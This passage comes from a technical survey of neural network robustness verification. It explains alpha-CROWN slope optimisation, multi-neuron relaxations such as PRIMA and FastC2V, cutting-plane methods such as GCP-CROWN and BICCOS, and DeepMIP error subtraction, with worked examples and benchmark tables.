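On CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, FROWN improved on CROWN by 4% with four layers, 1% with six and 9% with eight. *Fastened CROWN* describes the improvement as growing with depth, but here it fell between four and six layers. When the perturbation was measured in Euclidean distance, FROWN's result on the six-layer network was 0.6% worse than CROWN's. To save time on these wide networks, FROWN optimised neurons in groups instead of one at a time, which may explain the worse result if neurons in a group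 have to share slopes.

### alpha-CROWN

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) turned the choice of slopes into one large optimisation problem. Researchers now call the method alpha-CROWN.

Let α stand for the whole list of slopes, one for every unstable ReLU. For a fixed list, back-substitution gives a linear lower bound L(x, α) on the output, and concretisation gives the lowest value of that expression over the input region:

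B(α) = min over x of L(x, α).

The search looks for the list that makes B(α) as large as possible, with every slope between 0 and 1. For an upper bound U(x, α), it looks for the list that makes the largest value over x as small as possible. (The formula in *Fast and Complete* has the search over α the wrong way round, with a minimum for the lower bound and a maximum for the upper one. Taken literally, it would select the loosest bounds available. LeCates and Wu give the correct version.)

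The search for a lower bound works as follows.

1. Set the starting slopes with a fixed rule, usually the area rule.
2. Run back-substitution for each hidden layer and then for the output, and compute B(α).
3. Compute the derivative of B with respect to every slope.
4. Add the derivative times a chosen step size to each slope. Reset any slope below 0 to 0, and any slope above 1 to 1.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the bound already proves the property or the allotted steps have run out.

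This is projected gradient ascent, where "projected" refers to the resetting in step 4. Neural network training software can compute the derivatives automatically, because back-substitution consists of matrix products and choices that depend on signs.

Every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, so each round produces a valid bound. The verifier can therefore stop at any time and report the best bound so far, even if the search is far from its optimum. If an LP solver stops early and has found only a feasible point, the value at that point is at or above the LP's minimum and may not be a valid lower bound on the network's output.

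### The search on a one-neuron example

For the earlier example f(a) = ReLU(a + 0.2) − 0.5a, which has a true minimum of 0.1 over [−1, 1], the lower bound at slope α is

B(α) = 0.2α − |α − 0.5|.

The area rule starts the search at slope 1. With a step size of 0.25, it proceeds like this:

| Slope | Input where the linear bound is lowest | Derivative of B | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = −1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
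| 0.8 | a = −1 | −0.8 | −0.14 |
| 0.6 | a = −1 | −0.8 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | a = 1 | 1.2 | −0.02 |
| 0.7 | a = −1 | −0.8 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | every a | undefined | 0.1 |

The derivative is a + 0.2, the value that enters the ReLU, at the input where the linear bound is lowest. The area rule does not use this value. If the value is negative, the slope should fall, because a flatter line would be closer to the ReLU at that input. If it is positive, the slope should rise.

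After two steps, the bound is 0.02, which proves that f is positive. A verifier that only needs to prove this would stop. If it continues, the bound gets worse twice before reaching the exact minimum, because B has a sharp peak at 0.5 and a fixed step size can jump over it. Even from the peak, one more step with the derivative from either side would take the slope to 0.3 or 0.8 and the bound back to −0.14. For this reason, a verifier should keep the best bound found so far, and implementations often shrink the step size as they go.

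With one hidden layer, B is the minimum of functions that are linear in the slopes, so it is concave and every local maximum is global. In deeper networks, slopes in different layers multiply each other, and *Fastened CROWN* shows that the problem is generally not convex. Gradient ascent can therefore stop at a looser bound than the LP's, even though some choice of slopes attains the LP's bound.

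### Separate slopes for each bound

The three functions compared earlier, which all contain ReLU(a + 0.2), had best slopes of 0, 0.5 and 1. If one network computes all three, using a separate slope for each makes every lower bound exact, which no shared slope can do. The three calculations can use different lines and remain sound because each is a complete proof by itself.

Upper and lower bounds on the same target may also need different slopes when the network has more than one hidden layer. Later layers can give a ReLU a positive accumulated coefficient in the lower-bound pass and a negative one in the upper-bound pass. Both bounds then use the ReLU's lower line, but they may favour different slopes for it. This can't happen with one hidden layer, because the lower line appears only in the target's lower bound if the ReLU's weight is positive, and only in the upper bound if it is negative.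 To let the slopes differ, LeCates and Wu's tool, Luna, runs the optimisation twice with separate sets of slopes. They say that sharing one set often makes the bounds less precise.

The same issue arises in the hidden-layer passes, since each also has its own targets. Luna indexes each slope by the ReLU layer it belongs to and the layer where the pass began, so a ReLU can have one slope in the pass that bounds the next layer and another in the pass that bounds the output.

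### Optimising the pre-activation ranges too

The slopes in the hidden-layer passes determine the ranges [l, u] of later neurons, and those ranges determine the upper lines. The output bound therefore also depends on these slopes. Xu and colleagues include this dependence in the derivative, so that one gradient step adjusts the slopes in both the hidden-layer passes and the final pass.

This matters in the worked network, where CROWN's choice of slope 1 for the first layer gave an output bound of 8.4. Optimising only the slopes in the final pass does not improve the bound, because the only lower line that matters there belongs to r1, and the bound is 8.4 whatever its slope. An LP with the same ranges also gives 8.4.

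If the slopes used to compute the ranges fall to ½, however, the output bound drops to 7.07, and at 0 it drops to 6.6. Optimised back-substitution then gives a tighter bound than the LP that kept the original ranges, because it uses a tighter relaxation. An LP solver cannot do this in a single run, because the constraints would become nonlinear if l and u were variables.

Xu and colleagues show the same effect on a network of their own. The initial LP gave a much tighter bound than fixed slopes with the same ranges, but the optimised slopes soon gave a tighter one. When they built a new LP from the optimised ranges, its bound was slightly tighter still.

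Optimised slopes still cannot give a tighter bound than LP-ALL, Salman and colleagues' method, which uses LPs to compute every range as well as the final bound. In the worked network, both give 6.6.

Optimising only the output bound can loosen the ranges of hidden neurons, because a looser range sometimes gives a tighter output bound, as the earlier example with s1 showed. LeCates and Wu warn that this can make more neurons unstable and spread imprecision through later layers. Luna therefore stores the tightest limits found for each hidden neuron and uses them whenever the current slopes give looser ones. Simply replacing a looser limit would make the derivative zero for the slopes that produced it, and the optimiser could no longer adjust them. Luna instead uses the stored limit in the calculation but computes the derivative as if it had made no replacement.

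Another option is to reward tight hidden ranges directly by adding them to the quantity being optimised. LeCates and Wu decided against this because the two aims can conflict and their relative weight would need tuning for each network.

### What the search gained in 2020

Xu and colleagues built alpha-CROWN as the bounding step of a branch-and-bound verifier. They compared it with BaBSR, a verifier by Rudy Bunel and colleagues that chose cases in a similar way but bounded each one with an LP. The test problems came from three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks called Base, Wide and Deep, with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs.

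The new verifier optimised its slopes and processed hundreds of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Either change could explain a speed-up, so Xu and colleagues tested them separately. The table gives the average time per problem in seconds, with a limit of 3,600.

| Problems | LP baseline | Fixed slopes, many cases at once | Optimised slopes, one case at a time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
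| Base, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
| Base, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 362 | 42 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 |
| Wide | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

With fixed slopes, the verifier did not match the LP baseline even when it processed cases in batches, because the bounds were too loose to close them. Optimised slopes made it two to ten times as fast as the baseline without batching. Optimised slopes and batching together reduced the share of problems that timed out on the Deep network from 54% to 1.6%.

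The optimised bounds were not always tighter than the LP bounds. On the easy Base problems, the new verifier examined 2,589 cases on average, while the baseline examined only 585. But each case took the new verifier about 5 milliseconds instead of 0.9 seconds, so it had time to examine more of them. Some of this advantage came from hardware, since the LP solver ran on one processor core and could not use the GPU. When Xu and colleagues ran their method on one core without a GPU, it was still considerably faster than the baseline.

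The initial bound used 100 gradient steps and each later case only 10, with optimisation ending early if the bound became positive or stopped improving. Once the search starts splitting ReLUs, each case has extra conditions that these bounds leave out. Beta-CROWN later addressed this gap.

### Luna and the verification competitions

By 2026, alpha-CROWN was a standard component, and much of the remaining work was engineering. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna in C++ because the most widely used implementation, auto_LiRPA, runs in Python and is awkward to call from other programs. They ran both tools on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from the 2025 verification competition, VNN-COMP, with 20 gradient steps and the same learning rate. The next table gives the results for four of these sets on an A100 GPU. Width is the average distance between a target's lower and upper bounds, so smaller is better.

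| Benchmark | Luna width | auto_LiRPA width | Luna time | auto_LiRPA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 4.23 | 4.23 | 13.3 s | 25.4 s |
| LinearizeNN controllers | 43.44 | 48.35 | 5.0 s | 11.9 s |
| ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance | 863.74 | 879.27 | 3.9 s | 13.1 s |
| CORA image classifiers | 12,073.44 | 12,067.99 | 5.3 s | 11.9 s |

On the GPU, Luna was between 1.5 and 3.8 times as fast as auto_LiRPA across all 11 sets, and both tools finished every problem. On CPUs with a 300-second limit, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 problems and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. On small networks, the difference in running time is mostly start-up time, about half a second for Luna and 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA. The larger CIFAR-100 networks are a better test, and Luna took about half as long on them.

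The widths are nearly the same on most sets, but auto_LiRPA's are 11% larger on LinearizeNN. Two programs with the same method, step count and learning rate can evidently reach different slopes. LeCates and Wu found the largest disagreements on ACAS Xu among problems with small bounds. They attribute these to a nearly flat objective, where small implementation differences lead the tools to different local optima.

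The method has spread among the top tools in the verification competition VNN-COMP. The complete verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines alpha-CROWN with splitting, won every year from 2021 to 2025. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report this record in *Clip-and-Verify*, which describes a component of the same verifier. The two best tools of 2024 and 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both use auto_LiRPA to compute their bounds. Eight teams took part in 2025.

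At the seventh competition, held in Lisbon in 2026, the organisers ran every tool on standard cloud machines, with settings supplied by the tools' developers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The competition compares whole verifiers, including how they split problems and search for counterexamples, so a win is only indirect evidence for the way a tool chooses its slopes.

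### Activations other than the ReLU

A ReLU is convenient to optimise because every line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is a valid lower line. Other activation functions need a different set of lines. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, verify a network that reconstructs images sent over a radio link. The network uses the parametric ReLU, which outputs x for positive inputs and ax for negative ones, with a learned in training. The valid lower slopes then run from a to 1, and the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, as for the ordinary ReLU. Ordinary ReLUs would have been simpler to verify, but using them reduced image quality by about 2 decibels.

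For a general curve, one can fix a slope m and compute how far the line mx must move to clear the curve. Over a range [l, u], the smallest valid constant for an upper line is

b(m) = max over x in [l, u] of f(x) − mx.

*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) builds its method, SLiR, on this formula. The maximum occurs at an end of the range or at a point where the curve has slope m. A formula gives these points for the sigmoid and tanh, but not for GELU, Swish and other activations common in modern networks. For those, SLiR encloses the curve once between two chains of straight segments and computes the shift from the chains, so it needn't re-establish soundness at every gradient step.

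Any slope gives a valid line if the intercept is chosen correctly, but many of these lines are useless. For a ReLU, the highest valid lower line of slope 1.2 passes through (u, u), so its equation is 1.2x − 0.2u. It is below y = x, which is also a valid lower line, everywhere in the range except at u. SLiR avoids such lines by restricting slopes to those found along the convex hull of the curve. Without the restriction, it certified 25 images instead of 32 on a network with the LogLog activation.

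The same shift works for functions of several variables. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verify neural networks that control physical systems whose equations of motion are also nonlinear. They enclose these equations between piecewise linear surfaces, choose a slope for each variable, and shift a plane with those slopes until it lies entirely on one side of the surface. The resulting bound is sound for any slopes, so gradient methods can adjust them along with the slopes used in the network.

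Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on 100 images per network, before and after 20 gradient steps for each lower and upper output bound. The perturbation was 8/255 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. The "at most" columns count the images for which an attack found no counterexample.

| Activation | MNIST, start | MNIST, optimised | At most | CIFAR-10, start | CIFAR-10, optimised | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
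| AtanSq | 18 | 25 | 88 | 15 | 16 | 59 |
| GELU | 72 | 75 | 92 | 20 | 21 | 60 |
| LiSHT | 81 | 86 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| LogLog | 23 | 32 | 85 | 26 | 28 | 39 |
| Mish | 63 | 66 | 92 | 19 | 20 | 60 |
| Swish | 76 | 76 | 86 | 23 | 23 | 61 |

For most of these activations, the lines available to the search matter more than the search. On the MNIST network with Swish, the search raised the number of images alpha-CROWN certified from 34 to 47. SLiR gained less from its search, but its starting lines already certified 76. Where alpha-CROWN has no custom lines for an activation, it breaks the function into elementary operations and relaxes each one, which adds looseness that no choice of slopes can remove.

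### Costs and small gains

A search with T gradient steps needs T full rounds of back-substitution, each taking time quadratic in depth, and computing the derivatives adds to this time. On a six-layer tanh network, alpha-CROWN certified 10 images in 18.5 seconds with its starting slopes. With 40 gradient steps it certified 20, but the total time rose to 3,579 seconds. Each step took roughly five times as long as the initial calculation.

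Memory can be a tighter constraint than time. A network with ten hidden layers of 500 neurons has only 5,000 ReLUs. But if all of them are unstable, and the lower and upper limits of every hidden neuron each have their own slopes for every earlier ReLU, the hidden-layer passes alone involve 22.5 million slopes. Computing the gradient also requires keeping intermediate results from these passes in memory. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPU memory limited the verifier to 12,000 open cases before it had to call an LP solver.

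Whether optimising the slopes is worth the computation depends on what makes the bound loose. For example, once the worked network's bound reaches 6.6, further search cannot improve it.

In Kern and colleagues' tests, the gain from optimisation relative to its running time varied widely between networks. On the six MNIST networks, optimisation raised the number of certified images from 333 to 360 and multiplied SLiR's running time by 8.5. On the six CIFAR-10 networks, it raised the number from 103 to 108 and multiplied the time by 33. Kern and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks had narrower pre-activation ranges, which leave less choice of slope. On the Swish network, optimisation certified no additional images in more than five hours of computation, although 38 images remained neither certified nor successfully attacked.

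## Relaxing several inputs or neurons together, 2019 to 2026

The triangle relaxation of each ReLU uses only the range of its input. Since 2019, researchers have used more information in two ways. Some methods relax a ReLU together with the weighted sum before it, so that its bound can depend on each input of the sum separately. Others bound several ReLUs at once, using limits on how their pre-activations vary together. On the worked network, either approach can lower the bound from 6.6 to the true maximum of 6.

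### One ReLU and all the inputs to its sum

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues took the first approach in 2020. For r1 = ReLU(a + b), with a and b in [−1, 1], the triangle gives r1 ≤ ½(a + b) + 1. Keeping a and b as separate variables gives two limits:

r1 ≤ a + 1 and r1 ≤ b + 1.

Both are valid because neither input exceeds 1 and neither right-hand side is ever negative. The triangle's line is the average of the two, so it is never below the smaller one.

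In the same way, r2 = ReLU(a − b) is at most a + 1 and at most 1 − b. Adding r1 ≤ b + 1 and r2 ≤ 1 − b gives s1 ≤ 2, which is the true maximum, while the triangles gave 3. The other pair of limits adds up to 2a + 2, which can be as large as 4, so a verifier has to pick the right limits.

The general form covers any ReLU

y = ReLU(w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ),

where each xᵢ has its own range. Let pᵢ be the end of the range that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest, and qᵢ the end that makes it largest. Choose a set I of inputs and one more input h that meet two conditions. With the inputs in I at their p ends and all others at their q ends, the weighted sum is some v ≥ 0. When h also moves to its p end, the sum becomes negative. Then

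y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) + v(x_h − p_h)/(q_h − p_h),

where the sum runs over I. For r1, taking I = {a} and h = b gives v = 0 and the limit a + 1.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that these inequalities, together with the two lower edges of the triangle, describe the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over the box of inputs. Only the upper limit is tighter than the triangle's. For some neurons with n inputs, the triangle's upper limit is too high by an amount that grows in proportion to n.

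The difficulty is the number of inequalities. A neuron with 100 inputs can have more than 10³⁰ of them. But a verifier needs only the one that is lowest at a particular point, and it can find that one quickly:

1. For each input, compute how far it has moved from its p end towards its q end, as a fraction of the range.
2. Sort the inputs by this fraction, smallest first.
3. Add inputs to I in this order for as long as v stays at or above 0. The first input that would make it negative is h.

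Sorting n inputs takes on the order of n log n steps, while a method based on weighted medians takes on the order of n.

### FastC2V and OptC2V

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on these inequalities. FastC2V starts with one upper and one lower line per ReLU, as ordinary back-substitution does, but then replaces some of the upper lines. It first runs an ordinary pass and finds the input where the resulting linear bound is largest. From that input it works forwards through the network, giving each ReLU the value of the line that replaced it in that pass. If this value violates any of the new inequalities, the most strongly violated one replaces the ReLU's upper line. FastC2V then runs back-substitution again and keeps the better of the two bounds.

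In the worked network, the forward pass starts from a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and gives r1 = 0, r2 = 2 and r3 = 1. Only the ReLU of s3 breaks a new inequality, because its line gives 1.6 while its true output is 1. Two inequalities tie for the lowest value there:

ReLU(s3) ≤ 2 − ½r1 − r3 and ReLU(s3) ≤ 1 + ½r2 − r3.

The first lowers the output bound from 6.6 to 6.4. The second raises it to 6.8 because it is looser elsewhere, so FastC2V keeps the earlier bound of 6.6.

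Better choices exist. Using the first inequality for s3, ReLU(s2) ≤ r2 + r3 for s2, and s1 = r1 + r2, the output is at most ½r1 + 2r2 + 2. With r1 ≤ b + 1 and the usual upper line for r2, this becomes

output ≤ a − ½b + 4.5 ≤ 6.

An LP that contained all the inequalities would find this bound automatically. OptC2V approximates such an LP. It starts with the triangles, solves the LP, adds the most violated inequality for every earlier neuron, and solves again. In the experiments it did this three times for each bound.

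The next table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method proved robust and the average time per image. DeepPoly is back-substitution with the area rule. The triangle LP computes every hidden range with an LP, as Salman and colleagues' LP-ALL does. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no harmful change.

| Network | DeepPoly | Triangle LP | FastC2V | OptC2V | At most |
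|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 201 (51 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 392 (57 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 162 (0.9 s) | 242 (23 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 436 (55 s) | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 (7.4 s) | 743 (25 s) | 691 (16 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 (2.8 s) | 373 (38 s) | 390 (15 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

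FastC2V proved more images robust than the triangle LP on six of the seven networks tested, and took less time on all seven. The exception was the large MNIST network, whose training had already made it easy to verify. Optimised slopes can at best match this LP, so they would also have proved fewer images robust than FastC2V on the other six networks.

The gains are largest on normally trained networks. On the network with five layers of 100 neurons, OptC2V verified more than twice as many images as the triangle LP. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it verified 25 more. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also tried several rounds of swapping in FastC2V, but the extra rounds did not help.

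### Bounding two ReLUs jointly

Even the complete set of inequalities for each ReLU doesn't capture how one ReLU limits another. For example, r1 + r2 − a is never more than 1, but at a = b = 0 the separate inequalities allow r1 = r2 = 1, so they give a bound of 2, as do the separate triangles.

Looking at both ReLUs together gives a better constant. There are four on/off cases:

| r1 | r2 | r1 + r2 − a |
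|---|---|---|
| on | on | a |
| on | off | b |
| off | on | −b |
| off | off | −a |

Every entry in the last column is at most 1, so r1 + r2 ≤ a + 1. This is the bound with optimal bias from the earlier discussion of detached bounds. In terms of the two pre-activations, it is

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b) ≤ ½(a + b) + ½(a − b) + 1.

The verifier can lower the constant from 2, which the separate lines give, to 1 only if it also keeps the correlation between a + b and a − b. Their separate ranges allow the pair (2, 2), which violates the constraint because the left side is 4 and the right side is 3. No input produces this pair, but a verifier that has discarded the correlation cannot rule it out, so it cannot justify any constant below 2.

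The same idea removes the remaining error from the worked network. The separate ranges of s2 and s3 allow a sum of 5. If the verifier back-substitutes s2 + s3 as though it were a neuron, it finds that the sum lies between −4 and 4. The difference s2 − s3 equals 2·r3 and lies between 0 and 2. With these limits, the same four cases give

ReLU(s2) + ReLU(s3) ≤ ½(s2 + s3) + 2.

Adding s1 and substituting the affine layer shows that the output is at most 2·r2 + 2. This is at most a − b + 4, which is at most 6.

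### k-ReLU and PRIMA

Gagandeep Singh and other colleagues turned this idea into a general method, k-ReLU, in 2019. For each group of k ReLUs, it bounds the region that their pre-activations can jointly occupy, then splits that region into up to 2^k cases, one for each combination of on and off ReLUs. Each ReLU is linear within a case, so the case is easy to describe exactly. The method then computes the smallest convex region containing all the cases.

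Roth reports that, for a network with ten outputs and layers of 200 neurons, relaxing ReLUs in pairs made the volume of the box around the outputs seven orders of magnitude smaller than with DeepPoly, and relaxing them in groups of three made it nine orders smaller. The output ranges were therefore roughly five times narrower on average with pairs and eight times narrower with groups of three, so most of the narrowing already comes from pairs.

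Computing these regions exactly is slow, which limits the size and number of groups. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, replaced the exact computation with an approximation that never excludes a possible point. Their verifier works as follows:

1. Divide the unstable ReLUs of a layer into sets of, say, 50 or 100. Within each set, form groups of three that overlap only to a limited extent. A set of 100 has 161,700 possible groups of three, which is too many to use them all.
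2. Use back-substitution to bound each pre-activation in a group, along with the sums and differences of two or three of them. For a group of three, this gives 26 limits.
3. Split the region that satisfies these limits into on/off cases. Then add the ReLU outputs one at a time, merging pairs of cases at each step, so that most of the work takes place in few dimensions.
4. Add the resulting constraints to the triangle LP and solve it.

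An example in *PRIMA* uses the diamond formed by a + b and a − b with one corner cut off, and its result includes the joint constraint with constant 1.

The merging step is exact in up to three dimensions and loses a little precision in higher dimensions. For groups of four ReLUs, the exact computation took several minutes per group, while the approximation took less than 50 milliseconds. Müller and colleagues found that many small groups worked better than a few large ones, so they used groups of three in all their experiments.

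They compared the method with k-ReLU, OptC2V and the branch-and-bound verifier Beta-CROWN, again on 1,000 images per network:

| Network | k-ReLU | OptC2V | PRIMA | Beta-CROWN | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 441 | 429 | 510 | none | 842 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 506 | 528 | 624 | none | 911 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 736 | 771 | 775 | 773 | 804 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 399 | 398 | 446 | 462 | 482 |
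| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 459 | none | 483 | 493 | 613 |

On the four normally trained networks, PRIMA proved between 44 and 96 more images robust than the better of k-ReLU and OptC2V. Not all of this gain comes from joint constraints, because on fully connected networks PRIMA also tightened the ranges of individual neurons with LPs, and with a mixed-integer solver in the second layer.

PRIMA had mixed results against Beta-CROWN, which can split the problem into cases and runs entirely on a GPU. In a separate test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, PRIMA proved 57 robust on one network and Beta-CROWN proved 43. On another network, PRIMA proved 43 and Beta-CROWN proved 46. In the larger comparison, PRIMA's average time per image ranged from 11 to 395 seconds, most of it spent in the LP solver.

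Joint constraints also help with smooth activations. On tanh and sigmoid networks, PRIMA proved robustness for 14 to 34 more images out of 100 than DeepPoly did, but it took about 28 to 336 seconds per image, while DeepPoly took at most one second.

### Choosing only a few neurons

PRIMA forms groups in every layer. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, instead relax two or three neurons from a single layer together and use ordinary relaxations for the rest. Branch-and-bound verifiers already have rules for splitting the neurons whose relaxation loosens the bounds most. Shmuel and Katz adapt one of these rules to score each unstable neuron by how wide a range it leaves for the output. They then choose the highest-scoring neurons in the layer with the highest total score.

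Next, the method fixes the slopes of a joint constraint and searches for the smallest valid constant. It starts with the lines that separately bound the chosen neurons and adds or subtracts them in different combinations. For each combination, it computes a constant for every on/off case and keeps the loosest. Applied to the upper lines of r1 and r2, this calculation gives the constant 1, as in the four-case table. A pair of neurons has only four combinations of signs, and a group of three has 20. The method then solves LPs with the new constraints to tighten the ranges throughout the network, and repeats the process up to ten times.

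Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier from Katz's group, and ran it once before the search began. They compared it with DeepPoly and with a version that formed groups in all layers:

| | DeepPoly | A few neurons | Groups in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |
| Average time when solved | 751 s | 619 s | 4,622 s |

Using joint constraints everywhere was usually too slow to be worthwhile, but on one network with multiplication and softmax operations it solved all 36 problems, while the selective version solved 29.

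Most of the selective version's advantage over DeepPoly comes from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where it solved 98 problems and DeepPoly solved 33. Some of this gap may be due to the LP tightening, which the DeepPoly version did not have. None of the six networks used only ordinary ReLUs. The comparison also did not include optimised slopes, so it is unclear how much the method would add to them.

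### Putting joint constraints back into back-substitution

k-ReLU, PRIMA and OptC2V all need an LP solver for their final bound. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, removed this need with a method called GCP-CROWN. It gives each additional constraint a multiplier and optimises the multipliers by gradient, together with the slopes.

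The two-ReLU sum shows how this works. Since r1 + r2 ≤ a + 1, the quantity a + 1 − r1 − r2 is never negative. Adding β times this quantity to s1, for any β ≥ 0, therefore gives a valid upper bound:

s1 ≤ (1 − β)(r1 + r2) + β(a + 1).

Ordinary back-substitution can now finish the calculation. For β between 0 and 1, the separate upper lines turn the right side into a + 2 − β, which is at most 3 − β. Gradient steps therefore raise β to 1, where the bound is 2. Beyond 1, the coefficients of r1 and r2 become negative, and with slope 0 the bound is 2β, which increases with β. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop the search at any time, just as it can when optimising slopes. In the worked network, applying a multiplier β to the joint constraint on s2 and s3 lowers the output bound to 6.6 − 0.6β, which reaches 6 at β = 1.

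GCP-CROWN accepts constraints that connect neurons in any layers. They may also contain the yes-or-no variables of the MIP encoding, in which z is 1 if a ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. That encoding has two upper limits,

y ≤ uz and y ≤ x − l(1 − z).

The triangle's upper line is the weighted average of the two constraints in which z cancels. If another constraint also contains z, it can cancel part of the z term, so the average can use different weights. The slope of the upper line can then also vary between 0 and 1, whereas the methods in the previous section could adjust only the lower slope. To keep each step fast, GCP-CROWN sets these weights with a formula instead of optimising them separately, so its bound may be looser than that of the corresponding LP, even with the best multipliers.

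### Where the constraints come from, and how much they help

Integer-programming solvers routinely generate cutting planes, or cuts, which are constraints that shrink the relaxed region without removing any solution of the exact problem. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a standard solver sometimes needed very little branching on problems where fast verifiers ran out of time, because its cuts were effective. They therefore ran the solver CPLEX on the CPU with branching turned off, only to produce cuts, while GCP-CROWN ran branch and bound on the GPU and added new cuts as they arrived. GCP-CROWN worked on the easiest cases first, so that stronger cuts would be ready for the hard ones.

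The table compares this with Beta-CROWN, the same verifier without cuts, on 100 problems for each of the Base, Wide and Deep CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Time without cuts | Time with cuts | Cases without cuts | Cases with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 118 s | 4.1 s | 208,018 | 2,581 |
| Wide | 78 s | 3.0 s | 116,913 | 2,095 |
| Deep | 5.7 s | 3.9 s | 41 | 111 |

With cuts, the verifier solved all 300 problems. The averages exaggerate the usual speed-up, because each problem that timed out counts as 3,600 seconds. Three such problems account for 108 of the 118 seconds on Base, and two account for 72 of the 78 seconds on Wide. Cuts therefore helped mainly on a few very hard problems. On Deep, where Beta-CROWN already solved everything, cuts saved less than two seconds.

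A harder set, from the 2021 verification competition, shows the same pattern. It consists of 30 images with nine wrong classes each, or 270 separate properties. Fast methods such as optimised slopes proved all but 39 of these without any splitting. On the remaining 39, GCP-CROWN used between 318 and 4,162 cuts each. It verified 23 whole images, while the competition's best tools verified 11 and attacks ruled out all but 27. (The text of the paper gives 22, but 23 agrees with its results table and time-out rate.)

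On seven other networks, most of them adversarially trained, cuts raised verified accuracy by 1.5 to 6 percentage points over Beta-CROWN. On one large CIFAR-10 network, verified accuracy rose only from 46.5% to 48.5%, although the upper bound from attacks was 65%, and the average time rose from 32 to 58 seconds. The mixed-integer solver alone verified just 27% on that network, so it may have been too slow to find good cuts for a network of this size.

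BICCOS, which Duo Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the outside solver by taking cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. Suppose the search has proved the property in the case where ReLUs 1 and 2 are on and ReLU 3 is off. No counterexample can have this pattern, so the verifier can add

z₁ + z₂ − z₃ ≤ 1

to the cases that remain. BICCOS also tries to drop conditions that the proof did not need. If the state of ReLU 3 made no difference, the cut becomes z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, which rules out more. These cuts then enter back-substitution through multipliers, as in GCP-CROWN.

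## Measuring the accumulated error and acting on it, 2020 to 2026

The error identity gives the exact distance between a linear bound and the network's output at each input. The methods described so far are designed to keep this distance small without computing it. Since 2020, several verifiers have computed or estimated it, either to shift a bound closer to the network's output or to decide which ReLU to split into cases.

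### Subtracting the smallest error

In 2022, Zelazny and colleagues introduced DeepMIP, which shifts the bound. Let A(x) be a linear upper bound on the output at input x, and let E(x) be its error there, so the network outputs A(x) − E(x). Then

max (A − E) ≤ max A − min E.

The upper bound is too high by at least min E at every input, so it stays valid if we lower it by that amount. Ordinary back-substitution uses only the fact that the error is never negative, which amounts to taking min E as 0. This is correct if the bound touches the network somewhere, but if the bound is detached, meaning it touches nowhere, min E is positive and we can lower the bound.

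E depends on every layer at once, so minimising it directly would be about as hard as the original problem. DeepMIP instead deals with each layer's share of the error when back-substitution reaches that layer. Replacing the layer's ReLUs with lines raises the expression by

Σ |wⱼ| · gapⱼ(zⱼ),

summed over the unstable ReLUs of that layer only. Each zⱼ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, whose ranges the verifier already knows. The sum therefore contains a single layer of ReLUs, with none nested inside another. A MIP solver minimises it over those ranges, using one yes-or-no variable per unstable ReLU. DeepMIP subtracts the minimum from the constant of the expression and moves on to the next layer. For a lower bound, it adds the minimum instead.

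Minimising each layer's error separately is sound, but it can miss some of the available improvement because the layers may have their smallest errors at different inputs, and the ranges may allow combinations of values that no input produces. Zelazny and colleagues warn that the minimisations could also become slow in deep networks with large input regions or loose ranges. However, the exact minimum isn't necessary, because subtracting any proved lower limit on the error is sound.

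### DeepMIP on the worked network

The bound on s1 = r1 + r2 was a + 2, which is at most 3. The bound's smallest error is 1, so DeepMIP lowers the limit from 3 to 2, which is exact. This doesn't tighten the output bound, because the ReLU of s1 was already stable.

For the output, the first substitution gave the expression A = 2·r2 + (1/5)·r3 + 12/5. Its error is

E = A − ReLU(s1) − ReLU(s2) − ReLU(s3).

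The ranges are [0, 2] for r1 and r2 and [0, 1] for r3. Over this box, E is smallest at r1 = 0, r2 = 2, r3 = 0, where it is 0.4. The largest value of A is 4 + 0.2 + 2.4 = 6.6, so the output is at most 6.2. This proves that the output stays below 6.5, which ordinary back-substitution could not do.

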